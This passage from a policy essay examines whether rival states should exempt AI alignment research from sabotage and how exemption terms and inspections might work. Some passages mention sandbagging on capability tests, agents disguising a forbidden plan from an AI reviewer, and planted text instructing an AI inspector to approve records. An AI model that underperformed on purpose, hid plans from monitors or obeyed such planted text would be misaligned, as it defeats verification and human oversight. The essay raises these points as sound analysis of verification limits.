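The programme halves the chance of a loss of control but adds 35 percentage points to the chance that the rival will face a superintelligence under its adversary's command. On these figures, the rival should welcome the programme only if it considers a loss of control at least seven times as bad as its adversary's success. A government that believes a loss of control would kill everyone might accept that ratio, unless it would rather risk extinction than submit to its adversary.

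The result changes if the state is equally likely to make the attempt with or without the programme. If that likelihood is 50%, the programme would cut the chance of a loss of control from 25% to 5% and raise the adversary's chance of success from 25% to 45%. The rival would then prefer the programme if it thought a loss of control was even slightly worse than its adversary's success.

A promise of peaceful use would not settle the matter. Besides private information, Fearon identifies commitment problems as a cause of war, where two states would both benefit from a bargain but one can't trust the other to keep it later. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this to superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops it. Inspectors might establish that a programme's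 sponsor is sincere today, but not what it would do after becoming too powerful to sabotage.

This objection is stronger than the spillover objection, at least for programmes meant to control a superintelligence. It is much weaker for work on today's chatbots, because that work doesn't give anyone the power to dominate other countries.

### What refusal would cost

Small studies of existing models would continue after a refusal, since rivals are unlikely to attack them, but large safety programmes would suffer. If a state expects safety work to draw the same sabotage as capability work, the threat gives it no reason to prefer safety, and it may put its scarce chips into whatever brings the greater advantage.

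Whether refusing the exemption makes everyone safer depends on what sabotage would stop. If it stopped the whole project, it would also reduce the risk of losing control. If it disrupted the alignment work while capability research continued elsewhere, the sponsor could end up with an equally powerful system that it understood less well. Even an attack on a single training run might have this result, because saboteurs can't be sure that they will damage the model's abilities rather than its safeguards.

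A shortage of safety research might not deter a state from going ahead with AI development. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a close race would accept a double-digit chance of losing control if they thought the alternative was to fall behind. By contrast, they note, the Manhattan Project physicist Arthur Compton reportedly set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing leads states to trade safety for speed and makes catastrophes such as preventive war more likely. Refusing the exemption could increase the risk of losing control, by removing protection from safety work, and the risk of war, by leaving more targets open to attack.

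The rival's own safety research would lose protection too, because no state is likely to honour an exemption that its adversary has refused. The payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to describe the argument for racing can also illustrate this choice. Suppose two states each get 3 if both honour the exemption and 2 if both refuse. If only one refuses, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each state does better by refusing, yet both do better if both honour the exemption than if both refuse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object to this picture of racing, partly because one state's choice can influence the other's. The same is true of an exemption, since either state can withdraw its protection when the other does.

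An exemption may be less useful to its sponsor than this suggests, because it depends on every state capable of sabotage respecting it. If three rivals would each respect it with a probability of 0.8, independently of one another, the chance that all three will is 0.8³, or about 51%. One government's refusal can undo the others' restraint, so a government that accepts the exemption achieves little if the others refuse.

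A more certain drawback of refusal is concealment. Fearon notes that states hide their capabilities when revealing them would leave them open to attack. A laboratory that published its alignment work or described its data centres would help its adversary choose targets, so it would stop. Rivals would then have less to go on and could disagree more about who was ahead. Fearon shows how such disagreement can lead to war. In his example, two states dispute $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If both are certain that they would win, each expects to gain $80 by fighting, and no division of the $100 can satisfy them both.

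A rival that refused every exemption would also lose its best way to tell sincere programmes from covers. In the earlier example, sincere sponsors accept inspection 80% of the time because it can gain them an exemption. If the rival were certain to refuse, they would reveal secrets without any chance of an exemption, so they might accept no more often than covers do. The rival would then learn nothing from acceptance, and its suspicion would stay at 0.39.

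## How an exemption could be written to allow for spillover

A government willing to grant an exemption must specify which work it covers. It could define that work by the sponsor's declared purpose, a list of permitted methods, the amount of computing involved, the measured gain in capabilities, or conditions that the sponsor must meet, such as publishing its results or hosting inspectors. RLHF and automated alignment research are good test cases for any wording, because RLHF is the clearest past case of spillover and automated alignment research is the hardest programme to distinguish from a recursion.

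### Purpose, and the Biological Weapons Convention

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention exempts work by purpose. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins of types or in quantities that they can't justify for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A state may keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but it couldn't justify keeping tonnes of it. The convention doesn't list research among the forbidden activities, and it provides no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

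The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then greatly expanded its own weapons programme. In 1974 it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian biotechnology organisation. Biopreparat did make vaccines and other medicines, but many of its tens of thousands of employees worked on weapons. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Western experts argued for years about whether to believe them. Western governments grasped the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

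An honest programme can also look bad under a purpose rule. On 4 September 2001 the New York Times revealed three secret American projects. The CIA had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and tested it with harmless material. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from parts on the open market, to find out whether terrorists could do the same. It also planned to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had engineered, to check that the American vaccine worked against it. Officials called all three projects defensive, and they probably were, but Washington would hardly have accepted the same explanation from Iraq. The United States had also left the projects out of its annual declarations to other members of the Biological Weapons Convention, and in July it had rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections.

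Suspicion of this kind also helps cheats justify their cheating. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the United States had a secret weapons programme until he toured sites there in December 1991.

An exemption for any research whose purpose is alignment would have protected RLHF at every stage, from simulated robots to the models OpenAI sold in 2022. It would also protect any automated programme whose sponsor called it alignment, including recursive self-improvement. A stricter version could borrow the Biological Weapons Convention's wording about types and quantities, so that a rival could ask whether safety work needs such a large training run or so many agents. That test would be hard to apply because nobody knows how much computing alignment takes, whereas scientists know roughly how much anthrax a vaccine trial needs.

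### Lists of permitted methods

An inspector can compare training code with a list of approved methods, which is much easier than judging a purpose. But lists go out of date. Novichok nerve agents were not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of dangerous chemicals in March 2018, when attackers used one against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Member states agreed to add Novichoks in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020. The attack was still illegal, but only because the convention also has a purpose test, which bans any toxic chemical that someone intends as a weapon.

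An exemption that listed permitted methods would leave any harmless method it omitted unprotected, while omissions from a list of forbidden chemicals let dangerous ones through. A list written in 2016 would not have included training language models on human comparisons, so RLHF would have been unprotected until the parties added it. The list would then have protected a company using RLHF to train commercial chatbots as much as a safety team. Drafters could pair each method with an objective, such as RLHF to reduce deception, but inspectors would then have to check what the human raters were rewarding as well as which algorithm was running.

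A list of approved methods suits automated research even less well, because agents invent methods faster than a committee could approve them. Chen and colleagues' agents produced 1,601 methods in a single study. A committee that ruled on one method a day would need more than four years to get through them.

### Compute ceilings in MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed template for a limit on computing is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. It bans training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP) and does not restrict runs below 10^22. For a run between those limits, the developer must submit its code and data, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing at the training site.

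InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage used 60 petaflop/s-days (60 × 10^15 × 86,400 ≈ 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP), about half of the draft's lower limit. Article II defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Post-training is a run "executed after a model's pre-training" and has its own ceiling of 10^23 FLOP. InstructGPT's final stage would therefore count as a separate run, and OpenAI could have carried it out without telling anyone.

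| Training run | FLOP | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| One of Chen and colleagues' half-hour runs | At most 1.8 × 10^18 | No oversight |
| InstructGPT's reinforcement learning | 5.2 × 10^21 | No oversight |
| GPT-3's pretraining | 3.1 × 10^23 | Approval and monitoring |
| DeepSeek-V3's training | 3 × 10^24 | Prohibited |

OpenAI would not even have needed a monitored data centre for InstructGPT's reinforcement learning. The draft lets anyone keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations. At that rate, the reinforcement learning would have taken under four days. The 16 chips cost around $500,000 in 2025.

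Articles II and IV also don't specify whether successive runs on the same model count toward one total. If each run counts separately, a laboratory could split 10^23 operations of post-training into 20 runs of 5 × 10^21 and report none of them. An exemption with a ceiling would need a rule for adding runs together.

A fixed limit also becomes looser over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After two years, a limit of 10^22 would allow a model as capable as one that needed 9 × 10^22 at the start. Scher and colleagues would let a technical body lower the limits immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree.

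For automated alignment research, the bigger gap is that the draft mainly limits training. Using agents to read papers, write code and judge results means running an existing model, which counts as inference. Scher and colleagues chose to focus on training partly because, in August 2025, it wasn't obvious that existing models could contribute much to building superintelligence. That assumption is much less safe now that Anthropic reports Claude "leading" 26% of its AI research. Scher and colleagues warn that once models can contribute substantially, governments would have to control inference too, by more invasive means.

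### How the draft treats alignment research

Besides limiting training, the draft restricts research by its effect. Article VIII covers research including better training methods that would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the computing it needs. An international office would class each restricted topic as either controlled, meaning researchers may continue under monitoring, or banned.

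The articles that limit training and research don't exempt alignment, so a training method from a safety team would face the same questions as one from a product team. Article IV allows special permission for "safety evaluations", along with self-driving vehicles and medical technology, but evaluations only test a model. The United States or China can veto even that permission.

It isn't clear how the office would have ruled on RLHF. InstructGPT's small losses on standard tests suggest that RLHF didn't make it more capable. But raters preferred a version of InstructGPT less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size to GPT-3 itself, and a worried official could call that a dramatic reduction in computing. The decision would depend on whether usefulness to customers counts as capability, which the draft doesn't settle.

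In MIRI's plan, Scher and colleagues suggest that the halt might end once alignment researchers have years of success behind them, but Article VIII might prohibit some of the methods that would produce that success. The office could solve this problem by using controlled status generously.

To enforce the restrictions, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors inside selected organisations. The draft suggests auditors for projects "difficult to distinguish from Restricted Research", which describes many alignment teams. MIRI estimates that the leading companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, so interviewing a large share of them is feasible. A party can request a surprise challenge inspection at any suspected site, but both the United States and China must consent, so either could block an inspection of its own laboratories.

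The draft's list of approved techniques has a similar weakness. It applies only to runs above 10^22, and either country can veto a change to it. A rival could keep a promising safety method off the list for years without giving a reason.

### Measuring the gain

An exemption could cover any method that leaves a model's general capabilities roughly unchanged. Inspectors would judge this by testing two copies of the model, one trained with the method and one without.

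Whether RLHF passed would depend on the wording. It would probably pass if the inspectors put worked examples in the prompts, and fail badly if they asked customers which model they preferred. It might pass on a small model and fail on a large one. The treaty would have to specify the tests, the prompts and the size of the model. Even then, a company could train its model to recognise the test and do badly on purpose.

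Small gains are also hard to detect. Suppose both copies answer about 70% of 1,000 questions correctly, and their errors are independent. The 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 0.04

or four percentage points. To bring it down to one point, the inspectors would need about 16,000 questions. Giving both copies the same questions, as any sensible inspector would, should reduce that number.

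The test also comes after the work, so inspectors can use it to decide whether a sponsor may repeat a method on a larger model, but not whether the first experiment deserves protection. For automated research, they would have to test the agents as well as the models the agents train. In Chen and colleagues' study, a small model that became less sycophantic posed no threat, but agents that could run hundreds of experiments might. And a method that made a superintelligence perfectly obedient without making it more capable would pass every test of this kind.

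### Publication, joint work and resident inspectors

An exemption could set conditions on the sponsor's conduct and leave the definition of alignment fairly loose. An exemption that required publication would have covered RLHF, because OpenAI published it. Chinese companies soon used RLHF too, and a publication condition is meant to give rivals that kind of access. This would reassure a government that mainly fears falling behind, but not one that fears losing control of AI.

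Publication works less well for automated research, because the agents' code is of little use without a comparable model. Sponsors would also have good reasons not to publish some results, such as instructions for removing a model's safeguards.

In a joint programme, researchers from both countries would use the same agents and see the same results, so neither would gain a lead from the work itself. But each side would learn the other's working methods and might use them at home. Joint work on RLHF in 2020 would probably have given China's laboratories useful experience two or three years early, which American officials would have seen as a disadvantage.

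Resident inspectors suit automated research best, because the danger is that the sponsor will quietly give the agents different tasks. Scher and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles leaving former missile factories, but they could not enter the factories. Watching the gates of a data centre would reveal very little, because the evidence is in the code and records.

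| Basis of the exemption | RLHF, 2017–2022 | Automated alignment research | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared purpose | Protected throughout | Protected, along with any recursion under the same label | Covers can use it |
| List of methods | Unprotected until listed, then protected for any use | Mostly unprotected, because the methods are new | Goes out of date |
| Ceiling of 10^22 FLOP | Protected | Small studies protected, however capable the agents | Ignores inference |
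| Measured gain | Depends on the test | Protected unless inspectors also test the agents | Comes after the work |
| Publication | Protected, with gains for both sides | Protected, though rivals may be unable to copy it | Speeds everyone up |
| Resident inspectors | Protected if OpenAI had let them in | Protected while the tasks stay narrow | Exposes secrets |

### A combined exemption

Drafters don't have to choose one basis for everything. They could use a ceiling for small projects, where inspections would cost more than they were worth, and conditions for large ones:

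1. Research by people is exempt automatically up to 10^22 operations per model per year, with all runs added together. The same applies to research by AI agents on models well behind the frontier.
2. Larger runs are exempt if the sponsor gives notice and accepts inspectors, as is any programme in which agents do most of the research on a frontier model.
3. If tests at full size show a capability gain above an agreed margin, the sponsor shares the method with the other parties within 90 days or loses protection for further runs that use it.
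4. If inspectors think agents have moved on to general capability research, the parties consult before anyone withdraws protection.

These terms would still have exempted InstructGPT under the first clause. Any ceiling low enough to exclude it would also exclude many harmless university projects. A rival that signed would accept that a small, sincere programme may occasionally speed up AI development by a few weeks. It would lose little by not inspecting such programmes, because it could seldom detect them in time to sabotage them.

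Chen and colleagues' work on small models would be exempt automatically, but their experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 corrected an early version of Opus 4.8 would need inspectors. To separate the two, the parties would have to define "frontier", perhaps by the amount of computing used in the model's original training.

### Inspection without giving away secrets

Any exemption for large programmes depends on inspectors, and states have refused inspectors for good reasons. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring that reveals enough to show a state is complying may also reveal enough to help an enemy attack it. If no level of monitoring can show compliance without creating this danger, both sides keep arming even though a deal would leave them better off. Coe and Vaynman trace this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where the government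 feared that full inspections would expose it to its enemies.

Deterrence by sabotage makes the problem worse, because an inspector who learns how a laboratory protects its training runs also learns how to ruin one. Inspectors could also take home a training method worth months of progress, and a few pages of notes might be enough.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could do some of the inspecting and report only whether a site complies, though they describe the idea as speculative. A human inspector can't forget what he has seen, but the parties can erase a computer. An inspection might go as follows:

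1. During training, the host saves its code, data and regular copies of the model's weights. It gives the other side a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that reveals nothing about the contents but would no longer match if someone altered them.
2. Inspectors pick stretches of the training at random. The host reruns them on chips that both sides trust, and the results have to match the saved weights.
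3. In a sealed computer on the site, an AI system that both sides have examined reads the code and the agents' records.
4. The system answers a few agreed questions, such as whether the agents worked on anything except the declared safety tests. The parties then wipe the computer.

Ten yes-or-no answers can carry at most ten bits of information, far too little to smuggle out a training method. The reruns resemble a proposal by Yonadav Shavit (2023) in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, in which chips save occasional snapshots of a model's weights for inspectors to check against the developer's records. If a fraction f of the stretches is false and inspectors rerun n of them,

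Chance of catching the fraud = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With 1% of the record false, 300 reruns give a 95% chance of catching it.

The reruns can't reveal work on chips that the host never declared. The AI inspector is also a weak point. Whoever trained it could have hidden a behaviour in it that ordinary testing would miss, and the host could plant text in its records that instructs the inspector to approve them. In Chen and colleagues' study, agents tried eight times to disguise a forbidden plan from an AI reviewer, without much skill, and a government's engineers would try harder. Each country could bring its own inspector and compare the verdicts, though the host would have to be sure that neither system was leaking secrets in its answers.

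Imperfect inspections could still be useful. In the earlier invented example, 31% of the programmes that accept inspection are dangerous. If inspectors caught four-fifths of the covers and half of the sincere programmes with harmful spillover, and wrongly failed 5% of the safe ones, about 60 of the 407 programmes that passed would be dangerous. That is 15%, which is below even the strictest refusal threshold in the example, 17%.

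### Safety research that rivals could share

Governments could start with research they would be willing to do together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, judge topics by whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. They find that shared protocols and ways of verifying what an AI developer is doing may be suitable areas.

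Verification research is an especially good candidate for an exemption because it adds little to what models can do and would produce the tools an exemption needs. RLHF would have added more to capabilities, at least if usefulness counts as one. Tests for dangerous skills fall somewhere in between. Two governments could agree on how to run a test for bioweapons knowledge without showing each other the questions, which might help someone build a weapon.

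*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) has a broader scope. It came out of an April 2025 meeting with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including researchers from American and Chinese institutions. It divides safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after they are built. It also notes that some safety advances give no one much competitive advantage, and compares them to the safety research that rival aircraft makers share.

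The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities lists research that needs doing, so a government shouldn't treat all of it as safe to share or exempt. Research on building trustworthy systems includes training methods, which have produced the clearest cases of spillover. Risk assessment and monitoring mostly don't change a model's weights.

### What has come of the US–China dialogue

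The United States and China have an official forum for such questions, but have used it for very little so far. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that both governments say their dialogue is meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits". UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led a first round in September, and that both sides confirmed a second for 27 November. Officials were preparing the second round through their existing trade talks.

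The channel for reporting AI incidents was still mostly a plan in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not say who would staff it or what would follow an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each country would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for alerting each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country.

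Verification is further off. The Tribune's commentary *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* notes that the channel verifies nothing. It also reports that 22 political leaders called in September for the UN to consider a body that could check compliance, and that neither the United States nor China signed. President Trump said at the November summit in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, VOA reports. Three days before he met President Xi there, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. Two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

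None of these statements mentions protection for safety research. The closest is Bessent's plan to exchange best practices for testing models before release, which fits the shared protocols that Bucknall and colleagues consider suitable. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

States could also use the incident channel to give advance notice of large alignment programmes. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to warn each other at least 24 hours before test launches of long-range ballistic missiles, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack. Giving notice that a laboratory was about to put thousands of agents to work on alignment would require no inspectors and reveal few secrets. A rival couldn't verify the notice, but it would have good reason to be suspicious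 if it later discovered an unannounced programme of that size.
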